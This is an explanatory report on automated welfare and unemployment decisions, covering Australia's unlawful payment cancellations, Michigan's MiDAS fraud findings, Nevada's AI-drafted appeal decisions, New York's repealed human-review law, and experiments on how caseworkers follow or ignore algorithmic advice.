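DEWR identified 985 cancellations of this kind between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. Some reports give the number of people as 9,642 because the mark for footnote 2 ran into the number in the Ombudsman's report. After the secretary had decided to pause cancellations, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under the four-week reconnection rule, which DEWR paused on 24 September 2024.

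The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, until external lawyers raised it in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them at the first warning. The draft advice, however, made the risk to claimants clear enough to act on, and the department could have removed that risk in March by pausing one type of decision. It did not tell the Ombudsman about the problem until late November 2024.

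DEWR then reviewed the old cancellations in two stages. Staff first checked the existing records and repaid people if the original decision had not considered relevant information in them. They then contacted everyone else to ask about circumstances an official could have weighed before cancelling the payment, such as illness, transport, family violence and unstable housing. By 2 October 2025 DEWR had repaid more than $870,000 to over 600 people, an average of roughly $1,450, or about four weeks of benefit.

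The review left much of the work to claimants. Shepparton News reports that many had to produce detailed historical documents to get money back. Someone who had moved between temporary addresses since 2022 might have a good case but lack the documents to support it.

A wider compensation exercise began in October 2026. DEWR is using its data to find the people most likely to qualify and is inviting them in batches to claim, though an invitation does not guarantee payment. Anyone else can also apply, and claims can cover non-financial loss.

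### Doubts about the rest of the system

In the 2022 failure, the software correctly applied an outdated rule. A review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found that the software also could not be relied on to apply its rules correctly. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the review, the software had become increasingly unstable, and changes over the years had unexpected consequences that harmed some jobseekers. Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were appropriate, and found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intention of the law.

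In April 2020, DEWR's own IT team found that an error had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. During the extra time, they could lose money for missing a duty, and they would have struggled to spot the mistake from their own records.

The Ombudsman's August 2025 report dealt mainly with whether cancellations were lawful. A second report, in December 2025, covered whether the decisions were fair and reasonable, what part providers played, and whether the agencies were properly fixing the problems. Although the August report had not recommended it, the department's follow-up work now includes clearer public information on the difference between making a complaint and asking for a review. This matters because a claimant's complaint about rude or careless treatment may not reopen the decision that stopped their payments.

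After the second report, DEWR promised to put human decision-makers into the process. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), it said that a jobseeker's circumstances, such as the risk of homelessness or experience of domestic violence, would be comprehensively considered before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for missed duties.

Suspensions continued throughout. The Greens, a party that wants to end the system, cite 321,995 suspensions affecting 205,870 people between May and July 2025. They also say that a review that September could not give an assurance that suspensions were lawful. After the Deloitte review, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) called for a halt to the entire framework. A suspension is less serious than a cancellation because most people who reconnect will get their money back, but someone living on $400 a week may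 miss a rent payment while waiting for it.

### The safeguard that Parliament ordered in 2022

The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument for online employment services. According to the Ombudsman, the framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, privacy, accessibility, transparency, and freedom from bias. It also had to require reasonable steps to check the technology's quality, and decisions made using that technology had to be reasonably transparent to the people affected.

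For Dana, a framework like that could mean an explanation of why her payment stopped. It could also mean hearing from someone before it stopped, because natural justice ordinarily includes a chance to respond before an authority decides against someone. The listed subjects do not include a right to reach a person, although natural justice or accessibility might be hard to provide without one.

Parliament set no deadline. DEWR drafted a framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023, then put it on hold after the inquiry into Robodebt.

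That inquiry, a royal commission into the income-averaging scheme, concluded in July 2023 that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The Targeted Compliance Framework kept officials in the process, but they did not consider the question that could have saved a claimant's payment.

DEWR's secretary wanted to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions, which the Attorney-General's Department was preparing in response to the commission. The Ombudsman did not accept this as a reason for leaving claimants without protection. The law had already required the framework for more than a year when the commission reported, and the secretary could have made one and revised it later. In November 2023, a parliamentary committee also urged DEWR to develop the framework.

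DEWR also argued in its defence that the draft would only put existing protections into law. If so, those protections had not exposed the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman thought that properly developing the required safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error occurring and continuing for so long.

DEWR held a public consultation on a new draft of the framework in September 2026. At the end of October, DEWR was still considering the responses and the secretary had not made the framework. The draft covers technology used in decisions and services across all federal employment programmes. Parliament had ordered the framework more than four years earlier, but because it was still a draft, claimants such as Dana could not rely on it to demand an explanation or a hearing.

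### What restarted in October 2026

By July 2025 DEWR had paused all the penalties in the framework except suspensions for missed duties. On 26 October 2026 it brought two of them back, and it expects to restore the others in early 2027. Under the Act as it stood in October 2024, the wording differs between them:

| Decision | Wording in the Act | Paused from | Position at the end of October 2026 |
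|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend payment for a missed duty | May | Not paused | In use |
| Cancel payment for persistent failures | May | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Reduce payment for persistent failures | May | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Cancel payment for not reconnecting within four weeks | Must | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Suspend payment for refusing suitable work | May | 5 July 2025 | Resumed |
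| Cancel payment for refusing suitable work | May | 5 July 2025 | Paused |
| Cancel payment for losing a job through a voluntary act or misconduct | May | 5 March 2025 | Paused |

Simon Duggan, DEWR's secretary, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that no power would return until he was satisfied that the processes and software would work as intended and comply with the law. The October restart depended on system testing, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. The powers still on hold would wait for "enhanced human decision making".

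It is unclear how far the government's commitments to human decision-making apply to the four-week cancellations. DEWR's December 2025 promise covered any decision to cancel a payment for missed duties, and a person can reach the four-week limit after missing a single duty. But Duggan's enhanced human decision-making was for the other powers. The government had committed to human involvement in "key parts" of the process, and to applying discretion "where required by law". The commitment to discretion may not cover four-week cancellations, because under the law these payments "must" be cancelled.

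### Does anyone have to consider the case before the four-week cancellation?

As worded, the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* does not require anyone to consider a claimant's circumstances when the four weeks run out. The secretary must cancel the payment if the claimant has received notice of the reconnection requirement and has not met it within four weeks, unless an official has ended the suspension early. The Act's rules on reasonable excuses apply to penalties for persistent failures and to cancellations for refusing work, but not to this cancellation.

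Officials can prevent a cancellation by ending the suspension early. If Dana had gone into hospital, an official could have chosen an earlier end date, and the duty to cancel would not have applied. Duggan's statement that people can avoid cancellation by supplying a "valid reason" presumably relies on this power, since the cancellation clause has no such exception. The clause applies whenever the secretary "does not" set an earlier date, and it does not require the secretary to consider one first, though a lawyer might argue that the secretary should do so in every case.

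The secretary has more discretion over the initial suspension, because the Act says the secretary "may" suspend a payment. The Ombudsman quotes the explanatory memorandum as giving the secretary flexibility to decide not to suspend as well as not to cancel. By the Ombudsman's reasoning about cancellations for persistent failures, someone should therefore consider whether a suspension is appropriate, even if the claimant has clearly missed a duty. The later cancellation also depends on the suspension, since the four-week requirement applies only if a payment has been suspended. If software suspends payments without anyone exercising that discretion, a court could find the resulting cancellations unlawful too, even if DEWR did exactly what the Act says it "must" do at four weeks.

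The same power affected far more people than the unlawful cancellations that began the scandal. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), a joint statement with ACOSS and other groups, says that agencies cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. There were 985 cancellations for persistent failures in more than two years. DEWR has promised the most human attention for the rarer penalties and has made no similar promise for the common one, which has returned.

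The advocates sit on DEWR's own reference group for the framework, and complain that the department restarted it without answering their questions. They also doubt that DEWR and Services Australia can handle the extra phone calls, which is a serious practical objection. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that claimants receive notice before a suspension of what they must do to avoid it, which may include contacting their provider. An official can only end Dana's suspension early if someone learns that she is in hospital. If she can't get through, the official has no reason to intervene and the four weeks keep running.

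The Greens add that anyone who has failed to reconnect for four weeks is probably in serious trouble, perhaps in hospital or newly homeless. No figures show how common such cases are, and some people will have found work or stopped wanting the benefit. But an agency cannot tell from silence alone which group someone is in. Phoning people before the deadline would identify at least some of those in trouble, and the Act leaves officials free to help them.

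The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) goes further and says that the returning powers allow cancellation "without human oversight". That is largely right about what the law permits, but officials may still look at some cases, and DEWR refers to guidance for decision-makers. Still, a safeguard that exists only in guidance is harder for a claimant to insist on than one in the Act.

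A claimant who refuses a job as unsuitable may have to persuade someone that it is while her payment is on hold. Under the Act, a job is unsuitable if, for example, it would aggravate a medical condition or the commute would be unreasonably difficult. Wanting higher pay is not by itself a good reason to refuse. Shepparton News reports that Duggan told a Senate committee the remaining powers needed longer because returning them to lawful operation was more complex.

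### Mr R's year of reviews

A claimant who loses a payment can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) follows one man, Mr R, through that process. Centrelink cancelled his payment because he had no Job Plan, so he was not one of the 964 people in the Penalty Zone. It isn't clear whether software or an official cancelled it. But he had the same problem of a deadline that kept running while nobody put the relevant facts together.

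Mr R claimed JobSeeker Payment on 17 June 2025. At an interview on 23 June, he told Centrelink that he would be getting a medical certificate, and he supplied it the next day. The certificate covered him until 24 September, but Centrelink did not record the resulting exemption from his duties until 19 July. The interview had apparently started a 28-day period for agreeing a Job Plan, although nobody sent him a notice saying so.

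Centrelink granted his claim on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had no Job Plan, although his medical exemption was already on Centrelink's system. O'Donovan describes separate processes for granting the payment and enforcing duties, with nobody responsible for looking at both. An official who had checked the file on 23 July would have seen the exemption.

Mr R asked for a review on 11 August. The review officer upheld the decision almost eight months later, on 6 April 2026. The officer also mistook the decision for a refusal of Mr R's claim, when Centrelink had granted the claim and then cancelled it. A person had reconsidered the case at the claimant's request, as a right to human review is supposed to ensure.

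The tribunal ruled on 16 July 2026. It correctly identified the decision under review as a cancellation and found that Centrelink had not told Mr R what he had to do or by when. It also noted that there were no formal guidelines on using the discretion to excuse someone from the consequences of having no Job Plan. O'Donovan thinks tribunals rarely examine this discretion, partly because decisions about mutual obligations move too quickly.

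Once Centrelink had properly recorded the certificate, it paid Mr R from 16 July 2025. His payment should originally have started on 24 June, so the gap appears to have been about three weeks. He waited more than eleven months after requesting a review for a tribunal decision on that gap.

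## Michigan, Nevada and New York: software in unemployment claims and a law requiring human review

In Australia, an official considered a claimant's excuse before the software cancelled her payment. Michigan's unemployment agency went further in October 2013, when it began using software to determine, without human involvement, that claimants had committed fraud. Nevada has since begun using generative AI to draft decisions on unemployment appeals, which a human referee must check and sign. In 2024, New York passed a law requiring human review of automated benefit decisions, but it repealed the requirement before it took effect.

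### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS used logic trees, in which each answer leads to another question until the software reaches a result.

The process began when an employer's wage records did not match the claimant's report. The software's own arithmetic caused some of these mismatches. In another opinion, the district court explained that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, even if she had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Robodebt made the same mistake with annual income. Suppose Dana earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other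 nine. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $400 a week, so she seems to have hidden $400 in every week of her claim.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency on paper had 14 days to reply, and everyone else had 10. Certain answers led directly to a finding of fraud. Failing to return the form did too, as the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) confirms.

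After a fraud finding, the agency demanded repayment plus penalties. The software could also start collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages (taking part of someone's pay directly from the employer). Staff could carry out any stage except producing the questionnaire, but the software could complete every stage without anyone opening the file. Government Technology reports that the software decided cases going back as far as 2007, so some people were accused over claims they had made six years earlier.

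### Silence as an answer

Teddy Broe collected unemployment benefits in 2013 and stopped using his online account when they ended. In July 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided that he had been ineligible and sent its messages to that account. With penalties and interest, his bill came to more than $8,000. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts that he wrote to the agency in April 2015 explaining why he had not replied. The agency took his tax refunds in May and rejected his appeal as too late. It then reconsidered and ruled in his favour in November 2015.

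An agency needs some rule for people who never reply, or it could not close their cases. Silence is some evidence of fraud, because people who have cheated have a reason to keep quiet. But it is weak evidence, because honest people also miss letters and may greatly outnumber those who cheated.

A rule that treats an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of fraud can be wrong most of the time, even if claimants who committed fraud are less likely to reply. In a hypothetical case, software flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 have committed fraud. Sixty of those 100 ignore the questionnaire, as do 360 of the 900 honest claimants (40 per cent). The rule would be wrong about 360 of the 420 people who did not reply, or six of every seven.

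The mistake is worse when the claimant is accused of fraud, because fraud depends on intent. If good wage records show an overpayment and the claimant doesn't answer, it may be reasonable to ask her to repay it. But the records can't show whether she lied, misread the form or copied a figure from the wrong payslip. Before accusing her, someone could at least check that she had opened the message.

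Replying to the agency did not always help either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. Only at the end of September 2015 did the agency accept, based on information he had submitted, that he had been eligible all along.

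### What the reviews found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, applies to only some of its cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and that the state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent. According to Associated Press (2017), the computer alone had decided the cases in that first review.

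Staff had some involvement in most of the remaining cases of potential fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the computer identified these cases first and that they later involved staff and contact with the claimant. By May 2017 the agency put their number at roughly 28,000. Government Technology reported that their error rate was lower but still significant.

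That comparison gives some support for involving a person, though it is hard to know how much the staff did. According to the district court, the only way to establish that a human had taken part was to find that someone had edited the file. The record could look much the same whether an employee had corrected an address or spent an hour reading the claim.

In August 2017 the agency announced the final results of its review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It had reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). These cases were a different group from those in the first review, so subtracting one review's figures from the other's would not give a reliable error rate for the cases with staff involvement.

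These people had failed to respond twice, or had at least not appealed after the penalty arrived. An agency that judged its software by the number of appeals would have counted all 44,000 as correct decisions. Michigan's agency also had little financial reason to check them more closely. MIRS News Service reports that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and links the growth to MiDAS.

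Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and trained staff have made them since. But in 2021 a claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he still got calls every day about similar problems. The state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

### What claimants recovered

The agency refunded $20.8 million, less than $500 for each reversed case, although some people had presumably paid nothing before the agency dropped its demand. A refund doesn't make up for what someone went through to pay. One claimant told Michigan Public (2022) about working 12-hour days to cope with the deductions.

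Bauserman, Broe and a third claimant, Karl Williams, sued for damages in a state class action. They argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to proper notice and a chance to be heard. The state fought the case for seven years, arguing first that the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants had six months to bring a claim, starting when the agency first took their property. Bauserman had filed on 9 September 2015, so the class could include only people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March that year. This excluded Williams and other people whose money the agency had begun to take in 2014, even if MiDAS had made the same mistake about them.

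In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages, because the ordinary benefit appeals did not provide an adequate remedy. Two dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older legal test and refused damages under it. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court certified the class and gave the agreement preliminary approval in January 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

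Other claimants brought a separate federal suit against companies that had helped build MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let it proceed as a class action, so the suit could not cover everyone the software had accused.

### Nevada's drafted decisions

Nevada's tool is used after a claimant has appealed and had a hearing, whereas MiDAS decided cases before anyone had heard from the claimant. In 2023 Nevada had a backlog of more than 40,000 unemployment appeals left over from the pandemic, and it began working with Google that September. A year later the state approved a contract for the system, which Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* called the first of its kind in the country.

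A referee, the official who decides the appeal, holds the hearing over Zoom, and software transcribes it. The AI then processes the transcript and the documents, retrieves unemployment law and earlier appeals from a database, and drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. Retrieving sources before drafting, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to base a language model's output on real sources, though the model can still misread them or make things up. The referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. Otherwise she revises it, and the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) investigates the difference.

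The tool took much longer to get working than the publicity suggested. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation said that it had cut decision times by up to 75 per cent and that citizens were getting benefits sooner. Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The 75 per cent figure therefore probably came from tests, and it is hard to see how claimants could already have benefited.

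The tests had found serious mistakes. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed.

By September 2026 DETR had begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). No one had yet reviewed how often it made errors or whether referees accepted its drafts too readily. State senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard from people who were denied benefits and could not reach a person during their appeal. It isn't clear that the AI tool caused this, since claimants can also fail to reach someone at an agency that doesn't use AI. Another senator, Dina Neal, wants an audit and plans to introduce an AI oversight bill in the 2027 session.

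The safeguards mostly concern data and testing. Google may not see information that identifies claimants or use the data for its own purposes, and the data must stay in the continental United States. A committee was to check for bias and invented facts, meeting weekly while DETR adjusted the model and quarterly after launch. The contract also requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct at least 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the claimants affected would depend on a referee to notice the errors. The use of AI does not require claimants' consent, and The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece, says they can't opt out.

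### What does a referee have to read?

Officials promised to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). The Nevada Independent reports that the referee's check adds another 10 to 30 minutes to those five, and that a decision without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. An easy appeal could therefore take longer with the tool, though a hard one could still be much quicker. Going from 140 minutes to 35, for example, would save 75 per cent of the time.

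Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised time savings appear "only if the review is very cursory". That is too strong if typing up the decision takes much of the three hours, because a referee could avoid the typing and still think carefully about the case. But checking the evidence would take as long as before.

Suppose Dana's former employer says she resigned, while Dana says her manager told her not to come back. Her proof is a text message on page 40 of the documents. The AI misses it and drafts a clear, well-organised decision denying her benefits because she left voluntarily. Every sentence in the draft might match something in the transcript, and the law it cites might be right. A referee who checked only what was in the draft would find nothing wrong.

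To catch that error, she has to start from the evidence, looking through every document, including those the draft doesn't mention, and checking the disputed facts against the testimony. She would also need to read the legal provision itself, because the tool has cited the wrong one before. It would help if she wrote down a provisional view after the hearing, before opening the draft. Otherwise, automation bias may lead her to read the evidence as the draft presents it.

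One advantage in Nevada is that the referee has already heard the claimant, so she doesn't need to reread the whole transcript. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces some 9,000 words, which could take well over half an hour to read attentively. If the department ever gave the drafts to someone who had not been at the hearing, the 10 to 30 minutes allowed would be far too short for many cases.

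Investigating disagreements gives DETR a record of the tool's mistakes. But if revising a draft starts an investigation and signing it does not, a tired referee has a reason to sign. Austrian advisers had a similar incentive to accept the computer's grouping, because they had to write down their reasons when they departed from it. DETR could weaken the incentive to sign by also investigating a random sample of the drafts that referees accepted.

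Mistakes at this stage are harder to undo later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee accepts false information generated by the AI as fact, a court may have to let that finding stand.

There is a good case for trying the tool, because delay also harms claimants. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, thought it could be worthwhile if referees had enough time and support. Researchers at Yale and Stanford found that legal research tools of this type gave wrong or misleading answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, but they tested products from 2024 or earlier, and accuracy has probably improved since. However, the original emergency had eased before the tool decided any cases. Sewell said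 in 2024 that the backlog was already below 5,000.

### New York's definition of meaningful human review

While Nevada relied on a contract and its own procedures, New York tried to put human review into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, on 21 December 2024. Its main rule barred state agencies and anyone acting for them from using an automated decision-making system to deliver public benefits unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review". The rule also covered systems that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare.

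The act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control" of the automated process by one or more people who:

- understand the system's risks, limits and functions;
- have training in how to use it;
- have authority to step in or change the decision, including by approving, denying or modifying what the system recommends.

This is a reasonable description of a qualified reviewer, but it doesn't say what she has to do in a particular case. It doesn't require her to read the file or spend any set amount of time on it. Because it refers to control of the "process", an agency might have argued that a few trained supervisors overseeing thousands of automated decisions were enough. A Nevada referee who signed each draft after one minute could also meet the three conditions, unless a court read more into the word "meaningful". The act gave claimants no right to ask for a review.

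The act's definition of an automated system included predefined rules, so it would have covered software like MiDAS as well as machine learning. It left out spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar basic tools, and the act did not bind the legislature or the courts. Its treatment of unemployment benefits was confusing, because the list of public benefits named them but excluded any federal programme that the state administers. Unemployment insurance in the US is a joint federal and state programme, so an agency could have argued that it was exempt. That argument might have failed, because the act separately covered material impacts on a person's welfare, and stopping someone's unemployment benefit would usually have one.

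Agencies also had to assess each system before using it and at least every two years afterwards, testing it for accuracy, bias and security risks. If an assessment found discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system. Agencies had to publish the assessments and give the legislature a description of their existing systems, the suppliers and the human discretion the systems replaced. They could redact details to protect privacy, public safety or their own IT. They could also redact details about technology that detects fraud, which could have kept the public from learning how a system like MiDAS worked.

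### Two repeals

The human-review rules never took effect. They were due to start a year after the signing, but on 14 February 2025 Hochul signed an amendment that removed them, along with the assessments. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 822* (2025) replaced them with two disclosure duties. Agencies had to list the automated tools they used in employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion, and the state's technology office had to publish a yearly inventory of AI systems that directly affect the public. The inventory excludes "basic automation" and simple rule-based systems, so it could omit software like MiDAS, which the original act would have required a human to oversee.

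The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 8295-D* (2025), which Hochul signed that December, brought back the assessments and the same definition of human review, and extended both to local government. It left out the ban on using systems without such review. It required assessments for tools "permitted" under a section that dealt only with disclosure, so the duty to have a human reviewer was much less clear. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026) repealed all of these provisions in February 2026, again before they took effect.

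The Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical account from a free-market think tank, points out that both repeals followed private negotiations between the governor and legislative leaders. The public record therefore doesn't fully explain them. The sponsor wrote in a memorandum on the first amendment that some of the original provisions were unnecessarily burdensome.

Protection for public employees survived each round. Agencies may not use AI to displace staff or take over duties that employees now perform, and the rule now also covers most local governments. The Manhattan Institute objects that this blocks the most useful kinds of automation. The rule might also keep a caseworker involved in benefit decisions, because an agency could not simply give her job to a machine. But a union would be the natural party to enforce the rule, and it would be defending the caseworker's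 job. The rule does not entitle claimants to have a caseworker read their files, and it expires in July 2028.

### What New York has published

The first inventory, published on 30 December 2025, listed 19 tools from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Dru Rai, who heads the technology office, guessed that the inventory was "smaller than it should be". It left out, for example, chatbots that at least seven county social services departments use to handle calls. The office had not independently checked the entries. The next edition is due on 30 December 2026.

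The state's inventory lists Eightfold, an AI hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match jobseekers with vacancies. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening practices. The department says it has assessed the risks, but did not say whether it was taking extra precautions because of the suit. Jobseekers who learn of the tool from the inventory can ask about it, but the inventory gives them no way to challenge a poor match or have a person search for them instead.

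The remaining provision for human oversight is an administrative policy that the technology office issued in January 2024. In an audit published in April 2025, the state comptroller found that four agencies had no formal requirements for human oversight, Government Technology reports. The technology office had revised its policy a month earlier in response to the findings. A further revision in June 2026 partly loosened the policy by no longer requiring certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess AI risks together with the technology office.

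### When does a person first consider the case?

| Arrangement | When a person first has to consider the case | What has already happened to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, fully automated cases | After a protest, if the claimant makes one | A fraud finding and penalties, sometimes seizure of money |
| Michigan since August 2015 | Before a fraud finding | Possibly a computer-generated suspicion |
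| Nevada's AI-drafted appeals | At the appeal hearing, before the AI drafts a decision | An unfavourable first decision on her benefits |
| New York's 2024 act, never in force | No fixed point | Depends on the agency |

In 2015, Michigan moved human judgement to the point where it could prevent the most damage. If an employee had phoned Broe in 2014, she could have found out that he was not reading his messages, and he might have kept his tax refunds. By the time he wrote to the agency, it had already recorded a debt, and he had to persuade it to reopen a decision.

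In Nevada, claimants can explain themselves at a hearing before the software produces anything, but only if they appeal, so someone who misses the letter never speaks to a referee.

New York's wording did not specify when human review had to happen. An agency could have had a reviewer consider each case before a decision was made, or supervise the system and step in when something looked wrong. Under the second arrangement, Dana might lose her benefit without anyone having considered her case, even though the agency had trained staff with full authority to overrule the software.

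## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct automated advice

New York's repealed law described a human reviewer who understands the system, has training and can overrule it. Experiments show that people in roughly that position can accept bad advice from a computer, ignore good advice, or accept advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Each failure needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, if an agency tells caseworkers to be more sceptical of the computer, they may catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct results.

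Automation bias means accepting a system's output despite contrary evidence. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is clearly more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research showing that complex tasks and time pressure may lead people to rely too much on a computer. Work in benefit offices is often complex and done under time pressure.

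### Citizens and officials in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more readily than the expert's, and a second experiment with 904 people had the same result.

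The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who did not trust a computer more than an expert could still have trusted both too much. If a caseworker copies a wrong score into Dana's file, Dana is no better off because the caseworker would have copied a colleague's mistake just as readily. People answering a survey also don't face the time pressure of a queue of waiting claimants.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have solved the problem.

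In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had recently been in the news. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have differed from the public in other ways, or known which answer would look bad.

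An agency can miss selective adherence if it looks only at how many mistakes staff correct overall. Suppose a system wrongly gives low ratings to 100 jobseekers born in the country and 100 born abroad. Staff correct 40 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. They have fixed a quarter of the mistakes, but 90 of the remaining 150 affect jobseekers born abroad. General training on the software's limits might not change this. The agency would have to compare corrections between groups and investigate the difference.

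### The Swiss caseworkers who did not look

In 2005 Switzerland tested a system that advised caseworkers on which programme to choose for each jobseeker. For each option, it predicted how many months of stable work the person would have over the next year (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). Unlike Austria's later model, it let caseworkers compare the likely results of different kinds of help.

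In one example, the system predicted 6.7 months of work if the person joined no programme for now, 6.1 months with a computer course and 2.7 months with a job search or personality course. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red. Caseworkers could choose any option.

In 21 employment offices, Behncke and colleagues randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and left 137 without it. They also calculated predictions for the second group's clients to see how often those caseworkers picked the recommended programme without seeing the recommendation.

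Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Excluding Geneva, where staff ignored the system almost completely, 12 per cent of clients got the top recommendation within 90 days and 29 per cent got any option the system rated among the best. Both figures were the same for clients whose caseworkers could not see the predictions.

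Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate how opening a prediction affected decisions, in case the average had hidden an effect. For people already registered when the trial began, the estimated effect was zero. Caseworkers' usual choices were very different from the system's, so they were not already making the recommended choices.

These caseworkers ignored the advice, but the trial could not show that the advice was good, because hardly anyone acted on it. The caseworkers may also have had different goals from the system. It ranked programmes by predicted employment within a year, and Swiss law strongly favours a rapid return to work. But only about 25 per cent of Swiss caseworkers chose a rapid return as their main goal for low-skilled clients, while around 35 per cent chose lasting work and 40 per cent chose improving the client's personal situation. A caseworker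 who sends Dana on a long course so that she can still work at 60 may understand the one-year forecast but be pursuing a longer-term goal.

Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the predictions during a pilot, which would help show whether the predictions work. They doubt that the bonus would suit a national system. Caseworkers would have a financial reason to follow even predictions they thought were wrong, so they would be a weak check on the computer.

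Staff in Switzerland and Poland may both have done what took the least effort, although the two results look like opposites. Swiss caseworkers had to log in to a separate web application to see the advice, while Polish officials had to change a profile to depart from it, which they hardly ever did. If effort explains both results, an agency could lead staff who ignore a tool to approve all of its output just by making that output the default.

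### A risk score with an explanation

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied 156 counsellors at a European employment service, evidently Portugal's, since the screens were in Portuguese. From October 2019 to June 2020, a machine-learning model rated newly registered jobseekers' risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating.

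In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw the rating and the score behind it. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw six characteristics that had influenced the rating. Wan and colleagues then used outcomes collected in December 2021 to check whether the final ratings were right.

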